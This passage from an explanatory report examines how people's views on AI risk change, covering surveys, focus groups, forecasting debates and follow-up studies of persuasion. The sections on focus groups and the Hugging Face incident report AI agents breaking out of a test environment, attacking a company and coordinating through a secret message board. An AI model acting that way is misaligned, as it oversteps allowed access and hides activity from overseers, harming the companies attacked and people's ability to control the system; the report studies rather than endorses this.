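However, only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small and answers that varied, Field would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if their readers' final answers were about a full point apart on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but would probably still miss an effect like the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines produced among the public, so the specialists may have changed their views as much as anyone else.

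Field suggests two explanations for the lack of movement. One is that specialists hold settled worldviews. Some see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect it to become an agent with drives of its own. The other is that many sceptics have never studied the arguments. Of the people he surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated.

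The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, many of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship, and they would know the vocabulary. Specialists can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

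Field also asked what was wrong with the readings. One specialist objected that the text extended a trend line without allowing for a plateau, and compared this to expecting computer chips to shrink forever. This specialist had followed the argument and found a gap that a better text could try to fill. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The word "usual" could mean that this reader had considered such arguments before, or that they had stopped reading them carefully.

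### Focus groups before and after a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the American message-testing firm Engagious found a way to make the danger of AI seem more real to people who knew little about the technology. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show researchers which sentences they like.

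Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research. The firm's founder tests messages for trade associations and advocacy groups, according to NAR NXT's conference biography, *Rich Thau*. The summary presents its main finding as a story that builds support for safety rules, so the client probably favours such rules, though this is a guess.

In the script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, listeners were asked to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The summary gives no reason for the difference. Conservatives may have suspected the executives' motives or associated them with their political opponents. Either way, a list of eminent names like the one under the 2023 statement may not persuade liberals and conservatives equally.

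For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious removed the executives and described an actual event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

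Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings that the first groups had treated as scaremongering now seemed plausible, including to conservatives. The firm had expected that starting with familiar worries such as jobs, privacy and harm to children would give the speaker enough credibility to raise catastrophic risks, but the speaker also needed a real example. Engagious used familiar worries to lead up to talk of extinction, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues recommend them as a replacement for it.

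The summary reports neither the number of participants nor any dial scores, so readers cannot check whether "sizable" is accurate. Other things besides the incident also changed between the rounds. The new script included an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. News coverage also continued between the rounds. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have had to assign people at random to two scripts that differed only in the passage about the incident.

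Participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" in every company and tighter controls on exporting chips. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept the specific measures. Liberals liked the measures too, though some doubted that companies would obey or that the government could enforce them. People can evidently dismiss a warning about extinction and still support much of what the speaker proposes. Solution aversion may depend on how a speaker describes the remedy as well as on what it is.

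Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims. They also did not believe that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious called the arguments weak, so it is hard to tell whether people rejected optimism or just this version of it. The script also seems to have praised AI in general instead of answering the warning. A critic could have challenged the warning more seriously by replying that the agents were cheating at a test and never threatened anyone's life.

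### What the Hugging Face incident is evidence of

How far the incident should change somebody's mind depends on which part of the warning they doubted. It is strong evidence against the belief that AI systems only do what their makers intend. It also weakens the claim that loss of control is a problem for the distant future. But it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity, or whether people would fail to stop it.

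Critics can point out that the agents were not malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That would reassure someone who had been warned about robots that hate us, but to someone who had heard the more careful argument about badly specified goals, the agent's behavior is close to a small example of the predicted failure.

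Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A listener might conclude that one company was careless and that better security would solve the problem. This more ordinary explanation weakens the breach as evidence that AI could cause extinction, but it leaves the case for regulation intact.

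Some communication researchers think campaigners describe AI risk badly. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an essay in The Contrarian from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, argues that politicians spoke of the "rogue agents" as if they were characters in *Terminator 2*. In the institute's view, this makes AI seem unstoppable and distracts people from the companies that make it. Engagious's participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but they still supported regulation. Such comparisons therefore don't have to make people fatalistic, at least when the speaker goes straight on to specific policies.

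At first, the incident also affected public debate less than the focus groups might suggest. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July, yet most people in the August groups knew nothing about it. Widespread alarm came in September, when a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly about rogue AI. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* quotes Soares as saying that until then his message "never broke containment". *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even after that rise, AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

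Coxon's warning may have spread further because the hack had already made it believable, or it may have had the same effect without the hack. According to thezvi, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, was convinced of the danger before either event, by reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book. For someone like him, the hack confirmed an argument he had already accepted.

### Forecasters who argued for months

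The longest attempts to change people's minds about AI risk involved specialists and skilled forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually well. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win money for persuading others.

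The experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 9% for the superforecasters. The AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active.

One possible reason is that participants had many subjects to cover and did not fully explore their disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore organised a second project in April and May 2023, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven participants were concerned about AI, all of them experts in relevant fields, and eleven were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. They read material that the other side recommended and discussed it with a moderator. The median sceptic spent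 about 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant about 31.

At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's was still more than 160 times as high, down from 250 times. Each group had only eleven people, so one or two of them changing their minds could move the median, and even this small convergence may not mean much.

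The two sides agreed on more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. Their forecasts were also close over a longer period. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the project, discussed this with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that regards AI as a pressing danger, in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Many sceptics evidently consider AI dangerous but do not expect disaster this century.

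The remaining disagreement was mostly about how the world works. Sceptics thought that large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that people would respond to problems as they arose. The concerned participants thought that past experience was a poor guide to machines more capable than humans, and that such machines could easily end up with goals that conflict with ours.

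Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 5%, or 1 percentage point out of 20. A clear "yes" could change sceptics' minds considerably, but they thought it unlikely, and a "no" would reassure the concerned group only a little. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, describes the project as an exploration of the limits of such collaboration.

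Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, though those for 2100 cannot. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 review, found that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

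These results count against the sceptics' expectation of slow progress. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the sceptics in the second project already expected extremely capable AI by 2100 and still thought disaster unlikely. Most of the cruxes don't resolve until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the most promising one, but breaking out of a test environment falls well short of surviving indefinitely against human opposition.

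### Why informed people move so little

People who know the subject may barely change their minds because they are committed to a view and find fault with anything that challenges it. They may also have heard the arguments long ago and already taken them into account. If so, they are right not to change their minds, because hearing the arguments again adds no evidence.

Sceptics also look more stubborn than they are when changes are measured in percentage points, because they start so low. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that should move one person from 20% to 43% should move someone who starts at 0.12% only to 0.36%. Raising that sceptic to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A talk or discussion can hardly supply evidence that strong, so the sceptics' small movement is poor evidence that they are closed-minded.

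At Harvard, people who knew a lot about AI risk started with about the same estimates as people who knew little but changed them much less, so starting estimates don't explain the difference. The knowledgeable people mostly agreed with Soares already, so their smaller change wasn't resistance. The simplest explanation is that they had heard his arguments before.

That explanation raises the question of whether the newcomers' 12-point gain would last. If his arguments permanently raise people's estimates, those who had already heard them should have started out higher than the newcomers, but they didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since both chose to come. But the well-informed may also have once been just as impressed, and then changed their minds as the impression faded or they met objections.

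Field's specialists fit the explanation less well, because many did not know basic terms from the literature they were rejecting. Some may have known the ideas under other names, and others may have decided early on that the subject wasn't worth their time. Professional pressure could also have kept them from changing their stated views. His survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it included too few people to show even that the specialists' views changed less than the public's.

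The strongest evidence comes from the 2023 debate. The participants spent weeks on the subject and could state what divided them, so simple ignorance or a refusal to listen is unlikely to explain their disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing if each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Since the participants did go on disagreeing, they must have started from different assumptions or fallen short of perfect rationality. Their different expectations about how quickly the world changes suggest different starting assumptions, but loyalty to an opinion they had defended in public for years would look much the same.

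New evidence can show better than further discussion whether forecasters have only taken the old arguments into account or are defending a position. A forecaster who gave machines a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and then saw it happen, should now expect faster progress, whatever they think about extinction. Those defending a position will look for a reason why the result doesn't count, while the others will change their forecasts. The institute could ask its 2023 participants the same questions again and compare the answers with what each had said would change their mind.

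## Follow-up studies of how long changed opinions last

Kestin and Soares questioned their Harvard audience just before and just after the talk, so their figures can't show whether the newcomers were still more worried a month later. Most experiments with messages about AI also take their last measurement right after the message. Researchers who surveyed the same people again later, usually about topics other than AI, found that anywhere from none to almost all of the effect remained.

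### An experiment with essays on AI risk

In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. He reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Four of the essays argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. He assigned the essays by the last digit of each reader's birth date, which is unrelated to opinions about AI, so the assignment was almost as good as random.

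Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The four AI essays had about the same effect, and people who had read one were more concerned than people who had read the placebo. When Alexander surveyed his readers again a month later, about two thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups were still more concerned than the placebo group. In reply to a comment, he put the loss at about 0.2 points, which would leave 60% of the effect. Rounding alone can explain the difference between these figures because the effect is so small.

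A commenter counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and 2,347 to the second, so about 35% of the participants were missing from the second. If they had all gone back to their original opinions while everyone else kept two thirds of the change, retention would be 43%. That assumption is pessimistic, since some people didn't see the second survey in time. But readers who disliked the essays may also have been less willing to answer more questions about AI, in which case the second average came from a group that liked the essays more than the first group did.

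These readers were also unusual in that only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% said they knew it fairly well or better. They liked Alexander's writing enough to follow his blog, and one of the essays was his. He had removed the authors' names, though, and most readers couldn't tell who had written what. Another commenter suggested that people may just have been more willing to endorse a claim when someone was trying to convince them of it. A reader who gave a polite answer in the first survey could repeat it a month later, and it would count as lasting persuasion.

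Among people who knew only a little about the subject, concern rose by 0.8 points, and the increase seemed to last about as well as it did for everyone else, though the figures were noisy. This is some reason to expect the Harvard newcomers kept part of their new concern. But the experiment dates from 2016, when a long essay may have been the only thing a participant read about AI risk that month, whereas people now come across warnings and rebuttals in the ordinary news. In the more recent jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effects on policy preferences had vanished after about two months.

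### Opinions changed by a chatbot

Much of the newer evidence on retention comes from conversations with chatbots, which can argue with thousands of people individually and respond to what each one says. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with chatbots instructed to persuade them of a particular position. In the first experiment, talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% of the effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another, or roughly 4 points.

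The methods that made these chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so an opinion lasting a month is not a sign that the person learned something true.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 American presidential election, and surveyed participants again more than a month later. They compared the two groups again and also measured how well each person's change on the day predicted that person's change at the follow-up. For preference between the candidates, each point of change on the day predicted 0.34 points at the follow-up, so someone who had moved 10 points towards Harris during the conversation would on average still be about 3.4 points closer to her than at the start.

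This measure differs slightly from retention in the usual sense because it attributes every change in a person's answers to the conversation. If someone's finger slipped on the slider and they later corrected the answer, that would look like persuasion wearing off, while a drift towards Trump that began before the conversation and continued afterwards would look like lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues chose the method because it is better at detecting small remaining effects, and they consider such drift unlikely to matter over an eight-minute conversation. The direct comparison between groups gave a similar figure, 26%, but it was too imprecise to rule out that no effect remained.

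The results on voting intentions show how unreliable a single retention figure can be. On the day of the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by about 3.1 points compared with the pro-Trump one, and at the follow-up the difference was still 3.0 points. For intending to vote for Trump, the difference fell from 2.2 points to almost exactly zero. Chance could explain why one effect lasted and the other did not, because both follow-up estimates have confidence intervals about 5 points wide, and the intervals overlap by about 2 points.

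The most durable effect comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something else. In the first of two studies, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief had not measurably risen again ten days or two months later. The 95% confidence interval for the change over two months was about −2 to +2 points.

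About 14% of the participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

*Science*, which published the study, has since issued a formal warning about the data. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset, and that the researchers did not apply their exclusion rules as the article described. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results have the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 748 people in the first study. They still state in the accompanying summary that the effect remained two months later.

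The table shows these results beside those of the two experiments on AI. The last column shows what the results would be if everyone who dropped out had returned to their old opinion.

| Study | Opinion measured | Time until follow-up | Effect remaining | Effect remaining if dropouts reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Concern about AI risk | 1 month | about 67% | about 43% |
| Battiston and colleagues | Policy preferences on AI and jobs | about 2 months | none detected | – |
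| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between candidates | over 1 month | 34% | 25% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | about 100% | about 76% |

### Why the figures differ

How long a changed opinion lasts probably depends partly on the subject. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and a person may believe it because of one or two pieces of evidence. If a chatbot shows that a photograph was misdated, the believer loses that reason for good, though somebody may supply another. If the theory is obscure, the believer will hear little more about it in the following weeks. A voter during a presidential campaign hears arguments for both candidates every day, so a chatbot's case for one of them soon becomes a small part of what that voter has heard. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce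 Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a separate study supported by the ADL, an organisation opposed to antisemitism, also points to lasting effects on factual beliefs. It describes the reduction in belief as durable.

Views about AI risk include both factual beliefs and attitudes that resemble political opinions. The claim that a chatbot can't form plans is factual, and someone who drops it after seeing a counterexample may never return to it. How worried to be, or which policy to support, is closer to an ordinary political opinion, and the news keeps giving people reasons to revise it. This suggests that people would retain a specific fact from an AI-risk message longer than the concern it aroused.

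Tailoring is another possible explanation, since the conspiracy chatbot answered each person's own reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring directly, in one version by giving the chatbot a participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Tailoring added less than half a point to the effect measured the same day. It might still help an effect last, but nothing in their results suggests that it is powerful.

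Follow-up surveys can also affect what they measure. Costello and colleagues questioned people after ten days and again after two months. The first of these surveys may have reminded participants of the conversation, or of their earlier answer, and so helped the change last until the second. People who want to seem consistent may also repeat an old answer they no longer believe. Researchers could avoid both problems by giving each participant only one follow-up survey, with some randomly assigned to take it after a week and others after three months.

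### From retention to a half-life

A retention of one third after a month is hard to compare with a retention of three quarters after two. One way to put such figures on the same scale is to assume exponential decay, in which an effect shrinks by the same proportion in every equal period. The half-life is the time it takes to fall by half. If a share *R* of the effect remains after *t* days, then

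half-life = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*R*).

For the essays on AI risk, which kept two thirds of their effect after 30 days, this gives a half-life of 30 × 0.693 / 0.405, or about 51 days. For the conversations about candidates, which kept one third, it gives 30 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 19 days.

The half-life depends heavily on how much of the effect remained at follow-up. If 60% of the essays' effect remained, as Alexander's comment implied, the half-life drops from 51 days to 41, and if all the missing readers had reverted, it drops to 25. Lin and colleagues' retention figure of 0.34 has a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. If their follow-up was at 30 days, that interval gives a half-life of 14 to 25 days, before allowing for dropouts.

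A more basic problem is the assumption of exponential decay itself. Alexander measured opinions on the day and once more a month later, and any number of curves pass through two points. The effect might shrink steadily towards nothing. A third of it might disappear in the first week, as people forget details or stop being polite, while the rest is permanent. Or decay might follow a power law, as memory often seems to, so that it is fast at first and then slower and slower. The next table shows what each of these possibilities predicts when two thirds of the effect remains after 30 days. (The power law here is (1 + *t*)^−0.118, with *t* in days.)

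| Days since the message | Exponential decay | Power law | Quick loss, then permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 90 | 30% | 59% | 67% |
| 180 | 9% | 54% | 67% |
| 365 | 1% | 50% | 67% |

The curves match at one month but predict very different values at one year. A campaign group that assumed exponential decay would conclude that it had to keep repeating its message. If the last column were right, the group could reach each person once and move on to someone else.

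Averages make the curve even harder to guess, because people forget at different speeds. Suppose each person loses a change exponentially, but half of them have a half-life of 10 days and the other half a half-life of 200. The group's average drops quickly while the first half forgets, then falls much more slowly. Someone who measured it only in the first month would predict that the whole effect would soon vanish. Telling these patterns apart takes at least three or four measurements, continuing well beyond a month. The conspiracy study had two follow-ups and found no decay at either, so its results can't be used to estimate a half-life.

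### Forgetting and hearing the other side

A changed opinion can revert because the person forgets the message or because someone argues them out of it. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) separated these causes in *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes*. They surveyed Americans four times, with 2,898 people remaining in the last survey, and randomly varied which articles about climate change participants read during the study.

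News reports on climate science made people's beliefs more accurate and raised their support for government action, even among Republicans and people who denied that humans cause climate change. Both effects faded over the following surveys, even when people saw no counter-message. Opinion articles by climate sceptics weakened the effects further, but reports on the conflict between the political parties over climate change did not.

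If a country's opinions barely change even after years of accurate reporting, people may be accepting each article but losing most of its effect before they read the next one. That would fit these results, but it is easy to mistake for rejection in ordinary polls. The same could be true of warnings about AI, or of expert reassurances about them.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied the order of competing messages in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). Their two experiments concerned a proposal to limit urban growth and the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Opposing messages roughly cancelled out when people received them together. If days or weeks passed between the messages, most people ended up closer to the side they had heard last.

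Ordinary decay alone can make the later of two equally strong messages look stronger. Suppose a warning about AI raises concern by 6 points, a counter-message lowers it by 6, both effects have a half-life of 30 days, and the effects add up. If people hear both messages on the same day, concern doesn't change. If they hear the counter-message 60 days after the warning, only 1.5 points of the warning's effect remain, so concern falls to 4.5 points below where it would have been with neither message. After another 60 days, it is still about 1 point below. A survey on either date would make the counter-message look stronger. If the counter-message had come first, the warning would have looked stronger.

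The last speaker before a vote or a parliamentary decision therefore has an advantage, however good or bad their argument is. That advantage lasts only until the other side speaks again, so the side that can repeat its message more often should gain most over a long campaign.

In Chong and Druckman's experiments, people who weighed a message as they received it formed an opinion immediately, and later gave that earlier message more weight than the latest one. The experimenters prompted some participants to weigh the messages this way by asking how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the policy. They asked others to judge how lively the writing was, and those participants followed the most recent message.

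Experiments on AI messages nearly always ask people for their opinion as soon as they finish reading. If being asked helps an opinion last, the experiments overstate how long it would last in someone who read the same article casually and was never asked. Alexander's readers knew they would have to rate their concern, and people who come to a two-hour event about extinction have probably decided to think about it. The casual audience, which both sides most want to reach, should be the quickest to adopt the view in the latest message it hears.

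### How long inoculation lasts

Inoculation is useful only if it lasts until the person meets the argument it was meant for. In most of the laboratory tests, that happened within a few minutes. McGuire had predicted that protection against new arguments would first grow and then fade. In *Persistence of the Resistance to Persuasion Induced by Various Types of Prior Belief Defenses* (1962), he attacked students' beliefs immediately, two days later or a week later. Protection against new arguments was stronger after two days than immediately, but had declined after a week.

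Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the inoculation videos, carried out the main modern studies of decay. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), they had people play either *Bad News*, the game in which players spread invented news, or Tetris, and then rate the reliability of headlines. In the first experiment, they tested 151 people at regular intervals, and after three months the *Bad News* players still trusted misleading headlines less than the Tetris players did. In the second, with 194 people, they left out the tests in between, and after two months the remaining effect was small enough to be due to chance.

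Together, these two results suggest that rating headlines every few weeks was itself a treatment, because it made people practise what they had learned. A third experiment found no sign that participants had just memorised their answers to particular headlines. The samples were small. It is also still disputed whether the game improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious, so the effect that lasted three months may not have been an improvement in skill.

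A booster is a treatment that renews an earlier inoculation. Maertens and colleagues tested boosters in *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of inoculation by a game faded faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the effect last longer.

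The importance of memory is a problem for the vaccine analogy. McGuire's theory relies on people's motivation to defend a belief, but Maertens and colleagues attribute much of the decay in inoculation's effect to forgetting. People who have forgotten the lesson need only a reminder of it, whereas restoring lost motivation requires a new warning that the belief is under attack.

Repeating the lesson takes resources and may also make people more familiar with the message it is meant to counter. An AI company that tells its customers every month why they needn't fear extinction also reminds them that some people do. A campaign group has the same problem when it keeps refuting the claim that billionaires pay its members. The experiments on boosters measured how well people resisted misleading content, so they would not show whether the reminders had introduced people to content they would otherwise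 never have seen.

A conversation may protect people in a way that a lesson does not. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot questioned their reasons and admitted where the evidence was still incomplete. The researchers found signs that one such conversation could also make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. If that holds up, arguing with someone about one claim might prepare them for the next, much as McGuire expected of a refutation. It could also make them slower to believe in a real conspiracy, which the researchers would notice only if they also asked about true claims.

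### Whether reassurance fades as fast as alarm

None of these studies compares how long opinions stay changed after a warning about AI and after an equally effective reassurance. The jobs experiment came closest, because some people read an optimistic statement and others a pessimistic one. But after two months neither statement still affected policy preferences, and without an earlier follow-up we can't tell which effect disappeared first.

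Comparing figures from different studies would be a mistake. Alexander's essays raised people's fear of a danger and lost about a third of their effect in a month. The conspiracy chatbot reduced people's belief in secret plots, many of them dangerous, and its effect had not faded after two months. This difference doesn't prove that reassurance outlasts alarm, because the studies also differ in their participants, their subject and whether anyone answered the participants' own reasons.

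In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth, although the chatbot arguing against the theory produced more large changes. A later correction reversed the effect on people who had talked to the chatbot arguing for it. This shows that a correction can undo a mistaken alarm, but not how long either change in belief would have lasted without one.

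Another reason to expect some reassurances to wear off early is the "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive with time because people forget why they distrusted the speaker but remember the argument. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the evidence in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) and found that the effect does occur, mainly when the message is strong and people learn the reason for distrust after hearing it. That is the usual order when a critic responds to a warning by pointing out that the speaker sells AI or raises money from fear. The critic may reduce concern at first, but it may rise again as the audience forgets the accusation. Answering the argument would avoid this problem, because the audience would no longer find it convincing when they remembered it. Warnings have the same weakness if they mainly attack the motives of people who say that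 AI is safe.

Later events can also remind people of one message more than the other. A report of an AI system escaping from a test brings an old warning back to mind, and a month of using a chatbot without incident may do the same for a reassurance. News outlets report the escape and not the uneventful month, which might favour alarm, but most people use software far more often than they read about its failures. To separate these influences from memory, a follow-up would have to keep a control group and ask everyone what they had heard about AI in the meantime.

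To test this properly, researchers would randomly assign people to a warning, a reassurance or neither, after adjusting the two messages so that they shift opinion equally far at first. Suppose each message initially changes the share of concerned people by 6 points, and after a month one has kept two thirds of its effect and the other one third. The researchers would then need to detect the difference between a 4-point effect and a 2-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a yes-or-no question, they would need about 28,000 people in each of the three groups to return for the follow-up.

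The experiment would cost far less if it used a conversation with a chatbot, because it would need fewer participants. If the conversation moved opinion by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the British study, the difference between keeping two thirds of that change and keeping one third would be more than 3 points. Adjusting for each person's starting opinion also removes much of the variation between people. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 1,700 people per group would be enough at each date. Researchers have already run much larger experiments on other political subjects.

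## The reasons people give for dismissing AI risk

The experiments and follow-up studies measured how far opinions moved, but few of them asked people who rejected a warning why they had done so. In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. About 31% of them, 342 people, disagreed with it. (The 26% mentioned earlier comes from the organisation's previous poll, which had a different sample.)

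### What sceptics wrote in 2023

Researchers turn written answers into percentages by listing recurring themes and labelling each answer with every theme it mentions. Lance Bush labelled the answers first, and David Moss then reviewed them and labelled them again. They counted only views that people stated explicitly. "AI is nothing to worry about", for example, would not have counted as a denial that AI could cause extinction, though someone who wrote that presumably doesn't expect extinction. The percentages therefore probably understate how many people held each view. Rethink Priorities doesn't report how often Bush and Moss agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the results depended on their judgement.

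| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

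Rethink Priorities points out that "other priorities" and "not yet" appeared together in 7.9% of answers, more often than any other pair. Two themes this common would appear together in 7.8% of answers by chance (0.36 × 0.216), so the overlap is not evidence that one reason leads to the other. About half of the people who disagreed gave at least one of the two reasons.

Younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), perhaps because many of these answers named climate change or progressive causes. Older people were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%). The researchers had predicted neither difference, and comparing enough groups on enough themes will produce some differences by chance. The first difference (p = 0.0027) remains significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons, one per theme, but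 narrowly misses significance after a correction for 24. The second (p = 0.048) is not significant after either correction. The researchers split the groups at the median age of 30, so the "older" group includes many people in their thirties. All participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

### Objecting to the question

Many of the people who cited other priorities were objecting to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One called it "a little extreme". Such a person might still support rules to make AI safer.

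Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a similar objection to a survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts had asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and half put the probability at 5% or more. Dietterich was among the some 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, researchers had to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist, which not all of them expect.

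That assumption can make a large difference. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. This researcher should answer 10% if told to assume the machine exists, and 5% otherwise. A headline that reported the 10% without the assumption would double the researcher's actual estimate.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers were concerned. If many researchers who share Dietterich's view also declined to take part, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. But others had more ordinary reasons for declining. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

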